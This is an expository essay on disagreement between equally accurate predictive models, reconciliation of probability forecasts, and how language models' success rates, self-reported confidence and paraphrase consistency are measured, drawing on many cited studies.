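*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) gives an example with 100 cases. Each case has two yes-or-no features, with 25 cases for each of the four combinations, and the outcome occurs when exactly one feature is present. A linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and predicts the outcome if the total is high enough, can get at most 75 cases right. Four linear classifiers reach 75, and each fails on a different combination. Any two of them disagree on 50 cases, and no case gets the same prediction from all four.

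They then searched for rival models in eight sets of data on reoffending. In one set of 5,380 people, the best linear classifier was wrong about 33% of the time. One rival, with an error rate at most one percentage point higher, changed the predictions for 17% of the people. Counting all rivals within that margin, 44% of the people got a different prediction from at least one. That share ranged from 4% to 53% across the eight sets.

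These were yes-or-no predictions, which can flip when a probability moves from 49% to 51%. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun therefore looked for changes of at least 20 percentage points in the probability itself, among models whose training loss was within 1% of the best.

| Data | People whom at least one rival moves by 20 points | Most people whom any single rival moves by 20 points |
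|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 35.3% | 3.6% |
| Sleep apnoea | 95.8% | 1.2% |
| Rearrest | 51.4% | 5.4% |

The two columns differ so much because the researchers built each rival model to change one chosen person's probability. Almost any apnoea patient could get a very different probability from some good model, but switching to any particular good model would greatly change the probabilities of very few patients.

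Ordinary modelling choices can have larger effects. In *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019) used the records of 3.86 million English patients to build several versions of QRISK, a tool that estimates a patient's risk of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. Model A used the same variables as the version doctors used at the time. Model F added others, including anxiety, alcohol abuse, region and calendar year, and treated missing measurements differently.

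Among women whose risk was 9% to 10% according to model A, the middle 95% of model F's estimates ranged from 4.4% to 16.3%. For men, the range was 4.6% to 15.8%. English guidelines recommended considering a statin at a risk of 10%, so the choice of model could affect whether a patient was considered for one. Yet Harrell's C, a common measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, rose only from 0.86 to 0.87 for women.

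These models still aren't equally good in every respect. Calendar year caused the largest changes, because rates of heart disease had been falling by about 4% a year. A model that ignores the year should overestimate the risk of recent patients. Harrell's C can't detect this, since doubling every patient's risk would leave the ranking unchanged. Comparing forecasts with outcomes among recent patients could detect it.

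### Disagreement between language models

Language models sometimes agree closely. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models' probabilities for 104 football matches had an average pairwise correlation of 0.943. Combining their forecasts gave a Brier score only 0.0047 better than the models' average score. If the combination was a plain average of the forecasts, each model's probabilities were typically about four percentage points from that average.

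The differences are larger on other questions. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six older models 3,000 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, and didn't let them search for information. On questions settled from mid-2025 onwards, the four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. But on the 34 questions about geopolitics, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.229. Scores that far apart on the same questions mean the two models' probabilities differed by at least about 16 percentage points (root-mean-square), although with so few questions, luck may explain which model did better.

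### The Reconcile procedure

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, show how to use such disagreements to improve the models. Their procedure, Reconcile, needs cases with known outcomes that neither model saw in training. We choose a margin $\varepsilon$, the largest difference that still counts as agreement, and a share $\alpha$ of cases on which we will tolerate larger differences. Then we follow these steps:

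1. Collect the cases where the two forecasts differ by more than $\varepsilon$. Stop if they make up less than $\alpha$ of all cases.
2. Split them into those where the first model's forecast is higher and those where the second model's is higher.
3. In each part, compare each model's average forecast with how often the outcome occurred.
4. Find the largest error, taking into account both the size of the gap and the number of cases. Shift that model's forecasts in that part by the gap.
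5. Go back to step 1 with the corrected model.

In each part, one model's forecasts are all more than $\varepsilon$ above the other's, so their averages also differ by more than $\varepsilon$. The outcome has only one frequency in that part, so at least one model's average must differ from it by more than $\varepsilon/2$. Without the split in step 2, differences in opposite directions could cancel.

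For example, suppose two models rate the same 1,000 answers.

| Answers | Model 1 | Model 2 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 380 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 70 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 70 |
| 400 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 230 |

Both models are perfectly calibrated, and both have a Brier score of 0.165. They disagree on 200 answers, of which 70% are correct. On these answers, with a margin of 0.05, Reconcile lowers each model's predictions of 0.9 to 0.7 in the first two rounds and raises each model's predictions of 0.6 to 0.7 in the next two. The models then agree on every answer, and both Brier scores fall to 0.160.

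Neither model is perfectly calibrated any more, because the 400 answers still at 0.9 are correct 95% of the time. Roth and colleagues mention a related method, Merge, that makes the forecasts right on average for every combination of the two original forecasts. It would also correct the forecasts for these 400 answers.

### Why the models must come to agree

As long as the models disagree on at least a share $\alpha$ of the cases, one of the two parts contains at least $\alpha/2$ of all cases, and at least one model is off by $\varepsilon/2$ or more there. As in multicalibration, correcting a gap lowers the Brier score by the squared gap times the share of cases affected. Each exact correction therefore lowers one model's score by at least

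$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)^2=\frac{\alpha\varepsilon^2}{8}.$$

Brier scores can't fall below zero, so the corrections must end, and they end only when the models disagree on less than a fraction $\alpha$ of the cases.

Roth and Tolbert work out an example in which both models start with a Brier score of at most 0.1. They calculate that getting the models to agree within 0.05 on 95% of cases, with 95% certainty, would take about 800 rounds and 34,000 cases. The number of cases doesn't depend on how complicated the models are or how many facts they use about each person.

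However, these figures leave out constant factors. With the same settings, the explicit formula from 2023 allows up to 25,600 rounds. The data formula from that year, which rests on a cruder argument, requires about a billion cases to guarantee agreement on even 90% of them. Both formulas cover the worst case, and the example above needed only four rounds, so the figure of 34,000 is better read as a rough indication than as a guarantee.

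Reconcile is consistent with the finding that equally accurate models often disagree, because Marx and colleagues compared only linear classifiers, and a corrected model need not be linear. In their small example, one of the best classifiers predicts the outcome only when the first feature is present alone, and another only when the second is present alone. The outcome occurs in all 50 cases where they disagree, so Reconcile corrects each classifier once, and both then get all 100 cases right. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, combine pairwise corrections like these with other repairs and suggest training one interpretable model on the results.

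### One person and many people

Roth and Tolbert distinguish two reference class problems. The *individual* problem concerns one prediction, such as the probability that Alfred didn't pay. The problem *at scale* concerns a whole model. It arises when two models fit the frequencies in every class we have checked but give many people substantially different probabilities.

Roth and Tolbert argue that scale makes the problem easier. If a hospital has two models that often disagree about patients, the patients they disagree about form a large new class, and those patients' outcomes will show that at least one model is wrong. The hospital therefore never has to choose between two models that disagree widely and can't be improved. Nothing similar is possible for Alfred alone, and they say they haven't solved the individual problem.

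This argument is convincing for the hospital but less useful to a patient. Roth and colleagues discuss Kasey, who belongs to the small group on which the models still disagree after reconciliation. They reply that because such people are rare, it is practical to send their cases to a panel of experts or use whichever forecast is more favourable to them. Both policies are sensible, but neither gives Kasey a definite probability. Similarly, a promise that the reconciled models will agree on 95% of questions is reassuring before a user asks one, but if the models then give 0.9 and 0.6, the user's question is in the other 5%.

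The agreed number can also depend on which models we reconcile. Predictor A gave every answer 0.7, while B gave question 17 a confidence of 0.9. Reconciling A with B changes A's forecasts to B's, including 0.9 for question 17, but if we use the version of B that swaps the ratings of questions 17 and 83, A's forecast for question 17 becomes 0.4. The two versions of B disagree on only 2% of the questions, so a procedure that tolerates disagreement on 5% would leave both unchanged.

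Roth and colleagues show how to keep challenging a model with many more models while reusing one set of data. This would catch more errors, but a challenge succeeds only if it identifies a large enough group of questions on which the model is wrong, and Question 17 alone is too small a group.

Agreement doesn't imply truth either, as Roth and colleagues stress. Two forecasters who both give a 50% chance of rain every day agree perfectly, even if a third could predict every shower. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (Eaton, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves that several standard training methods can make the predictions of independently trained models as close as we like, even when the models remain inaccurate.

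Language models may also agree because they make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because all forecasters who give 70% to an event that doesn't happen make the same error, even if they reasoned independently. Even so, agreement from a second model is probably weaker evidence than agreement from an independent forecaster.

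### What to infer from 0.9 and 0.6

Suppose one calibrated model gives a probability of 0.9 that two medicines interact, and another gives 0.6. Neither model's calibration record is evidence against the other's number. But a user who sees both numbers knows that the question belongs to a narrower class, the questions to which the first model gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.6. The most useful figure is how often the answer is yes in that class.

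Calibration alone doesn't determine this frequency. In the table of 1,000 answers, 70 of the 100 answers with this combination were correct, but any number from 50 to 100 would have been possible with both models still perfectly calibrated. If the models had disagreed on only 50 answers in each direction, the frequency could have been anything from 0% to 100%, so it doesn't have to lie between 0.6 and 0.9. An evaluator who has tested both models on the same questions could measure the frequency, and a user with that joint record should rely on it.

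Without a joint record, the user can look for a reason for the difference, and one possibility is that the models had different information. Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, gave language models stored search results for 150 prediction-market questions so they could change the search service or the model separately. Changing the search service moved a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the best and worst models. If one model had read the current prescribing information for both medicines and the other hadn't, the first model's number would usually be the better guide. If the models normally agree as closely as the seven football forecasters, a gap of 30 points would suggest something unusual had happened.

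If the user finds no reason to prefer either number, the average, 0.75, is a reasonable choice. Eaton and colleagues use an old identity for two forecasts $p$ and $q$ of an outcome $y$:

$$\left(\frac{p+q}{2}-y\right)^2=\frac{(p-y)^2+(q-y)^2}{2}-\frac{(p-q)^2}{4}.$$

With forecasts of 0.9 and 0.6, the last term is 0.0225. Whether or not the medicines interact, the squared error of 0.75 is lower by this amount than the average squared error of the two forecasts. So even for a single question, averaging the forecasts has a lower expected squared error than choosing one by tossing a coin. The average can still be worse than the better forecast, as it is here if the medicines do interact, because 0.9 is then closer. The identity also doesn't make 0.75 the frequency of interactions among questions like this one. In the example, that frequency was 0.7.

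The disagreement matters only if it could change what the user does. With the earlier costs of $1 to check an answer and $5 for acting on a wrong one, checking is worthwhile when the probability that the answer is right is below 0.8. A user who would have trusted the answer after seeing only the first number should check it after seeing both. If a mistake cost only $2, checking would be worthwhile only below 0.5, and the user could act on the answer without deciding which model to believe.

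## What asking a model the same question many times can measure

A language model can answer the same question a thousand times, whereas a patient lives through the next ten years only once. The model starts from the same state each time, with no memory of its earlier answers. An evaluator can therefore observe how often it gets this one question right without having to decide which other questions are similar.

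Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, define the success rate on a question $q$ as

$$s(\pi,q)=\Pr_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid q)}[\,a\text{ is correct}\,],$$

where $\pi$ is the model together with the settings it uses to produce an answer $a$. The fraction correct among $K$ samples is an estimate of this rate.

Dawid worried that taking an exam repeatedly might change Karl, so that even an endless record of his attempts wouldn't reveal a risk he had at the start. Answering a question doesn't change a model, so over many samples the fraction of correct answers settles at a value that was fixed before the first one. As long as the developer doesn't alter the model in the meantime, this rate is a good candidate for what Popper called a propensity.

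### Seven correct answers out of ten

Suppose two medicines do interact, and we ask a model ten times whether they do. It answers "yes" seven times and "no" three times, so we estimate its success rate at 70%. The estimate is rough, since a standard 95% interval runs from about 35% to 93%.

As with the composite number 91, each answer is either right or wrong, and the rate describes the process that produces the answers. A user who received one of the three "no" answers has a wrong answer, and asking again won't make that answer correct.

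The user can't work out the success rate, because that requires the correct answer, which the user doesn't have. The user can see only that seven of the ten samples say the medicines interact. The estimated success rate is 0.7 if they do interact and 0.3 if they don't.

### Training a model to predict its success rate

Developers often have the correct answers, so they can train a model to predict how often it will answer a question correctly. *Position* calls agreement between the predicted and actual success rates *question-conditioned calibration*. Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) was an early version of such a prediction.

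Developers can compare a model's predicted chance of answering a question correctly with the fraction correct among many sampled answers or with the result of a single answer. If the model makes its prediction before answering, predicting its true success rate on that question minimizes expected squared error in both cases. Averaging many samples only makes the training signal less noisy.

The choice of training target matters more when the model gives its number after the answer. In the medicines example, training on the success rate would push this number towards 0.7 for all ten answers. Training on each answer's correctness would push it towards 1 for seven of them and towards 0 for the other three.

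Finlay and colleagues trained their models to give one number of each kind, and tested this by swapping the two targets. In their larger model, the swap raised the calibration error of the later number from 0.025 to 0.143 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 0.111 to 0.256 on TriviaQA. In their smaller model, the swap made almost no difference on maths problems like those used in training. They report calibration only for the later number, so these results don't show how well the earlier one predicts the success rate.

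The earlier number can also have a flaw that calibration error doesn't measure. Finlay and colleagues compared their method with one that gives its confidence only before reasoning. On maths problems, this second method had a calibration error of just 0.023, but its AUROC was 0.508. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model had probably learned to give nearly the same confidence for every problem.

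### How settings change the rate

A model draws each token at random, and a setting called the *temperature* controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. A temperature of $T$ raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. The table shows the effect on a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3 at temperature 1.

| Temperature | Success rate if "yes" is correct | Success rate if "no" is correct |
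|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

At temperature 0, the model always gives its likeliest answer, so it succeeds either every time or never.

The rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. If single samples are right 70% of the time, the majority answer among five is right 84% of the time, and at least one of the five is right 99.8% of the time.

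A model's accuracy also depends on the prompt and on how much the model reasons. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 students had collected by asking a model each question 50 times. On the same GPQA questions, prompts for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4.1 mini's average success rate by 6.7 percentage points. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, from low to high, its majority-vote accuracy on maths problems rose from 86.6% to 92.0%.

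A model that can look up the two medicines in a database will have a different success rate from the same model without the database. Tools can also fail. *Blind Spots* (2026) asks models to predict their success at command-line tasks and compares the predictions with repeated attempts. An attempt that ends in a technical error counts as a failure, so the measured rate includes equipment failures as well as the model's own.

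The 0.7 is therefore the rate for a whole procedure. This is less of a problem than choosing a reference class for a patient, because a developer can measure the rate under the exact settings users will have.

### What agreement among samples is worth

Without the correct answer, a user can still measure how far the samples agree. An influential method is *semantic entropy*, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues presented in 2024. As *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) explains, it first groups answers that mean the same thing, so that two phrasings of one answer don't look like a disagreement. If $f_g$ is the share of samples in group $g$, the entropy is

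$$H=-\sum_g f_g\ln f_g.$$

Seven answers against three give 0.61. Ten identical answers give 0, the lowest possible value.

But ten identical answers can all be wrong, giving perfect agreement and an observed success rate of zero. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error *self-consistent* if a model's default answer is wrong and 15 further samples all mean the same thing. Among the Qwen and Llama models they compared, larger models made far fewer errors of other kinds than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors.

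In four small models, semantic entropy distinguished ordinary errors from correct answers well, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but its AUROC for self-consistent errors was only 0.36 to 0.54. This failure follows almost directly from the definition, because identical samples have the lowest possible entropy.

Newer models make fewer mistakes, but many of those that remain recur each time the question is asked. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) gave GPT-5 1,037 LSAT questions five times each. Taking the majority answer corrected 18 of about 28 first-attempt mistakes and introduced no new ones. When the strongest models still missed a question, they had typically given the same wrong answer all five times.

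Agreement was a much worse guide in Ding's data. In 77% of the GPQA cases, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, but the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. For GPT-4.1 mini with step-by-step reasoning, the majority answer was wrong in 28% of the cases with that much agreement. These percentages are imprecise because the students wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model versions. Ding repeated part of the experiment with recorded versions, and GPT-4.1's samples again agreed more than the smaller model's but were no more accurate.

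*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) reports accuracy of 42% to 83% when agreement is high, and calls such agreement "graded evidence of correctness, not certification". Agreement of 0.8 therefore shouldn't be read as a 0.8 probability that the answer is correct. To get a probability, we need to know how often answers with the same level of agreement have been correct on similar questions, so we again have to choose a reference class.

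Reasoning has two opposite effects on this evidence. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, and drew eight answers to each problem. If $n$ of them are wrong and $n_a$ give the particular wrong answer $a$, the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers match is

$$C=\sum_a\frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

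With three wrong answers, $C$ is 1 if all three match, 1/3 if two match and 0 if none do. Switching reasoning on raised the average $C$ in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger model on a set of maths problems. But it also made wrong answers rarer, and the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%. Althoubi found that the two effects roughly cancelled out, so majority voting helped about as much with reasoning as without it.

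### Self-knowledge or general difficulty

Kadavath and colleagues showed that a model can learn to predict its success. This alone doesn't show that the model has information about its own abilities, because it might predict its success rate fairly well just by recognising hard questions, much as a teacher can guess which exam questions most students will fail. Later studies therefore check whether a model predicts its own success better than another model can predict it.

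Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama would answer correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. These similar scores are weak evidence against self-knowledge, because Llama answered 78.3% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have done about as well. Their better evidence is that a small model trained on the records of eight models predicted Llama's correctness much better than Llama's own confidence did.

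Moran and Whiting (2026) ran the most direct test in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*. They gave 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, six sets of 421 to 1,000 questions about general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. Before each question, a model had to say whether it could answer, yes or no.

Suppose model A replies that it can answer a question and model B replies that it can't. If these replies reflect each model's own abilities, A should tend to do better than B on such questions. Moran and Whiting measured this relation for every pair of models with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 0 if there is no relation and 1 if it is perfect. The average was 0.037 on general knowledge, 0.025 on olympiad mathematics and 0.072 on an easier set of maths problems. When they compared only models with similar overall accuracy, the relation disappeared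 except on the easier maths.

The exception came from pairs in which only one model was trained to reason. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it first, then reported the result. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge, because they wanted to know whether a model can judge its abilities without using them. But confidence based on an attempt may be more useful to a user.

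They also asked one typical model per set the yes-or-no question 20 times and used its share of "yes" replies to predict its success. The table compares the AUROC of this share with the AUROCs of the average reply from all the models and of a simple program that mainly counts words such as "maybe" and "wait" in the model's reasoning about its confidence.

| Questions | Model | Its own replies | All models' replies | Word counts |
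|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Gemini Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Mathematics | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Olympiad mathematics | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Scientific programming | Llama 3.1-70B | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| General knowledge | GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

On a sixth set, MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o's own replies and the average both scored 0.63, and the word counts scored 0.71. The average usually predicts a model's success better than the model does, which suggests that most of the useful information is about general difficulty. The word counts show that the models' reasoning sometimes contains information missing from their final replies.

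The study's main weakness is that it reduces confidence to yes or no. A model with a 90% chance of success and another with a 60% chance might both say yes, and the comparison would then miss a difference in their self-knowledge. The main analysis also uses only one attempt at each question, so chance affects which model does better. Both problems would make self-knowledge harder to detect. The results are therefore good evidence that yes-or-no statements contain little self-knowledge, but weaker evidence that the models have none.

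Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, did find some self-knowledge by looking inside three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own internal activity while it read the question or another model's. Over all questions, the two kinds of classifier did about equally well. But the two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, which could hide any self-knowledge. On factual questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, classifiers using the model's own activity did about 5% better. They had no advantage in mathematics.

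This selection probably exaggerates the advantage. If the other model's activity reflects its own chances of success, it will predict the wrong result on the questions where the two models' results differ. But it can mislead this way only if it contains information specific to that model, so the result is still evidence that such information exists. The result doesn't show that the models can express this information when they state their confidence.

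*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tests instead whether models act on their confidence. GPT-4o answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then saw them again with an option not to answer. The researchers measured each question's difficulty by GPT-4o's success rate over 20 runs with the options shuffled. The model's earlier confidence was a much better predictor of which questions it would skip than this success rate was. An increase of 0.1 in confidence made skipping about 12 percentage points less likely.

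In Gemma 3 27B, the researchers also added patterns of internal activity typical of high or low confidence. The model skipped 7.0% of questions with the strongest push towards high confidence and 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence. This is good evidence that confidence affects what a model does, but it doesn't show that the confidence is well informed. GPT-4o skipped 57% of the questions, yet its accuracy on the rest was only 69%, compared with 64% when it had to answer them all.

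Some companies use several models and send each question to the one most likely to answer it correctly. Moran and Whiting's results suggest that asking the models whether they can answer is a poor way to choose between them. Lugoloobi and colleagues instead trained predictors on each model's internal activity and past results. On one set of maths problems, choosing models this way matched the accuracy of the best single model at up to 70% lower cost. Much of that saving could come from sending easy problems to cheap models, which requires only a good estimate of general difficulty.

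## When two wordings count as the same question

Evaluators who ask a model the same question many times usually keep the wording fixed, but users' wording varies. One person types "Do these two medicines interact?" and another types "Is it safe to take these together?" Suppose the model denies an interaction with confidence 0.9 after the first wording and 0.7 after the second. We need a rule for when two wordings count as the same question before we can say how confident the model is about it.

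### Four possible rules

The strictest rule requires the two wordings to be identical, character for character. A program can apply this easily, but a single typing error makes a new question. The rule can also treat different questions as one, since "Is it raining here?" is a different question in Paris than in Rome.

Another rule counts two wordings as the same question if they have the same truth conditions, meaning that they are true in exactly the same possible situations. Probability theory normally works this way because it assigns probabilities to sets of situations, not to sentences. In *The objects of credence*, the philosopher Anna Mahtani adapts an example from Gottlob Frege that challenges this rule. Hesperus, the evening star, and Phosphorus, the morning star, are both the planet Venus. There is no situation in which Hesperus is bright and Phosphorus isn't, yet someone who doesn't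 know they are the same planet can reasonably be more confident that Hesperus is bright than that Phosphorus is. Mahtani (2024), in *Precis of The Objects of Credence*, argues that objective chances, unlike this person's confidence, don't depend on which name is used.

We could instead count two wordings as the same question if they mean the same to a competent reader. List (2023), in *Probabilistically coherent credences despite opacity*, thinks it is irrational to give different credences to "Orwell is a writer" and "Orwell is an author", but not irrational to do so for "Orwell is a writer" and "Blair is a writer". George Orwell was the pen name of Eric Blair, and a reader can understand both names without knowing this.

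The last rule depends on whether the person or model answering has the same evidence about both wordings. An astronomer should treat Hesperus and Phosphorus, two names for Venus, as one topic, but a beginner may not know enough to do so.

| Wordings | Same string | Same truth conditions | Same meaning to a competent reader | Same evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Orwell a writer? / Is Orwell an author? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
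| Is Hesperus bright? / Is Phosphorus bright? | No | Yes | No | Only for someone who knows they are one planet |
| Is it raining here? (in Paris / in Rome) | Yes | No | No | No |

List shows that a beginner's credences can still obey the probability axioms if we count as possible every combination of answers that the person can't yet rule out. Someone who doesn't know that Orwell was Blair's pen name might give a probability of 0.1 to both being writers, 0.7 to only Orwell being one and 0.2 to neither. Their credence is then 0.8 that Orwell was a writer and 0.1 that Blair was, and the probabilities of the combinations add up to 1.

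This approach could excuse any difference between wordings. If a model gave different confidences to "writer" and "author", we could say that it hadn't ruled out an author who isn't a writer. We therefore need an independent reason to think that the answerer should recognise the two wordings as equivalent. One simple test is to show a model both wordings and ask whether they could have different answers. If it answers no, any difference in its confidence when it is shown them separately is a mistake.

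Most experiments use the competent reader's rule. Researchers, or another language model, reword a question in ways they judge to keep its meaning, then compare the results.

### How much rewording changes

A model's confidence in the same answer to the same question can depend on how we ask for it. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 trivia questions. After each model had answered, they asked for its confidence in three ways, one of which was to ask for the probability that the answer was wrong and subtract it from 1. Compared with the original request, the other two changed the confidence by 0.043 to 0.084 on average and moved 4% to 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8. A user who checks answers below 0.8, as in the earlier example, would have treated those answers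 differently depending on which request they used. Part of the change in Sonnet's numbers may be random, since the researchers couldn't control its temperature.

Rewording a question can also change how well a model answers it. *TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) gave typed decision models customer messages and a rule for rating their priority from 0 to 4. For example, a request to change an email address gets 1 point, plus 1 if the customer is angry and 1 if the customer is a large business. Jev, the most accurate model on this task, was also the most sensitive to wording. Its accuracy varied by 24 percentage points across different wordings of the same rule. For Kev, a family of open models, accuracy varied by 12 to 18 points.

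In another test, the models had to detect fraudulent emails. Jev's accuracy fell by 23 points when the question became "Is it safe to treat this message as genuine?" Some of that drop may not reflect mistakes, because "safe" suggests a higher standard than "probably genuine". A cautious person might answer no to both "Is this fraudulent?" and "Is it safe?" about the same email.

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) avoided this ambiguity by using questions that differed only by the word "not". They took 160 texts, each with exactly one correct label out of three, and asked "Is it true that the label is X?" and "Is it true that the label is not X?" for every label. The probabilities of "yes" to the two questions should add up to 1. Li, He and Li compared Jev with Qwen3.8-27B, and obtained Qwen's probabilities both from its first token and by asking it to state them.

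| Source of the probability | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Pairs more than 0.1 off | Pairs with both answers on the same side of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen, stated | 0.122 | 12% | 12% |
| Qwen, first token | 0.293 | 67% | 42% |

With the first-token method, Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs. Jev did much better, but its errors were about five times as large as random variation could explain, judging by how much its answers changed when Li and colleagues repeated the same questions. Results differ between models. Li and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-5's probabilities for opposite statements added up to almost exactly 1.

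Forecasting questions need similar checks because nobody can score the forecasts until the events happen. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure inconsistency by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. For two wordings with forecasts $p$ and $q$, their formula becomes

$$-2\ln\left(\sqrt{pq}+\sqrt{(1-p)(1-q)}\right).$$

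A pair fails if this is at least 0.01, about the value for forecasts of 50% and 60%, or of 1% and 4%. On one set of questions, o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, failed 56% of the paraphrase checks and 58% of the negation checks. On a second set, it failed 53% and 52%. Some of these failures probably come from random variation between runs, which the checks don't measure separately.

The order of the information can matter too. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) found that paraphrasing left a model's probabilities within a preset margin in 93.8% of cases in one set of tests and in every case in the other, but that reordering the same information did affect them. *RoParQ* (2025) tests each wording of a multiple-choice question with the options in eight different orders, and counts a model as reliable on that wording only if it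 is right every time. A model with an independent 90% chance of being right in each order would meet this standard only 43% of the time.

Rewording questions often changes average accuracy much less than it changes individual answers. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that paraphrasing changed the accuracy of six models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, by at most 2.6 percentage points. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), accuracy on school science questions fell by 6 to 10 points for two small models. But changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. If rewording makes 10 correct answers wrong and 9 wrong answers correct, accuracy on 100 questions falls by one point, although 19 results changed. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports changes in both directions and attributes the overall gain or loss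 to how closely the original phrasing matched the model's training data.

### Why calibration doesn't reveal the problem

Suppose we ask a model about the same four statements in two wordings. The first two statements are true and the other two are false.

| Statement | Truth | Confidence, wording 1 | Confidence, wording 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | True | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
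| 3 | False | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 4 | False | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |

Here confidence means the probability that the statement is true. The model is perfectly calibrated under each wording, because the statement it gives 1 is true, the one it gives 0 is false, and one of the two it gives 0.5 is true. Its Brier score is 0.125 both times. Yet rewording changes its confidence in every statement by 0.5. (The example doesn't depend on certainty. If each row stood for ten statements, of which 9, 9, 1 and 1 were true, we could replace 1 with 0.9 and 0 with 0.1, and the differences would still be 0.4.)

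The average difference is zero, and it has to be. If $p$ is the confidence under one wording and $q$ under the other, calibration gives

$$\mathbb{E}[p]=\mathbb{E}[y]=\mathbb{E}[q],$$

because the statements are true or false whichever way we word them. The changes must therefore cancel on average, however large they are individually.

Multicalibration doesn't help even if we list the two wordings as separate groups, because the model is already calibrated within each. We have to compare the model's confidence in each statement under the two wordings. This comparison doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so developers can make it on real user questions and on forecasts about the distant future.

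A forecaster can be consistent without being well calibrated or knowledgeable. Paleka and colleagues point out that one that gives 50% to everything passes every paraphrase and negation check. They found that forecasters with better paraphrase consistency tended to have better Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.57 on questions from prediction sites but only 0.13 on questions based on news articles.

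### Support theory

People's probabilities also depend on how we describe an event. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Koehler explain this by supposing that people judge descriptions and not the events themselves. Each description $A$ has some support $s(A)$, which reflects how much evidence for it comes to mind. The judged probability of $A$ against an alternative $B$ is

$$P(A,B)=\frac{s(A)}{s(A)+s(B)}.$$

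A more detailed description tends to bring more evidence to mind. Suppose we ask how likely it is that someone died of natural causes, and the support is 6 for "natural causes" and 4 for "unnatural causes". The judged probability is 60%. If we describe natural causes as "heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause", the parts might have support of 3, 2 and 3. The total is 8, and the probability rises to 67%, although both descriptions cover exactly the same deaths. Tversky and Koehler call this *unpacking*, and their experiments confirmed that it raises the judged probability of the event described. Unpacking the alternative lowers that probability.

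The theory also predicts that people's probabilities for two opposite possibilities add up to 1, but their separate probabilities for three or more possibilities add up to more than 1. Later experiments supported the first prediction less well. Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found totals both above and below 1 for two opposite possibilities.

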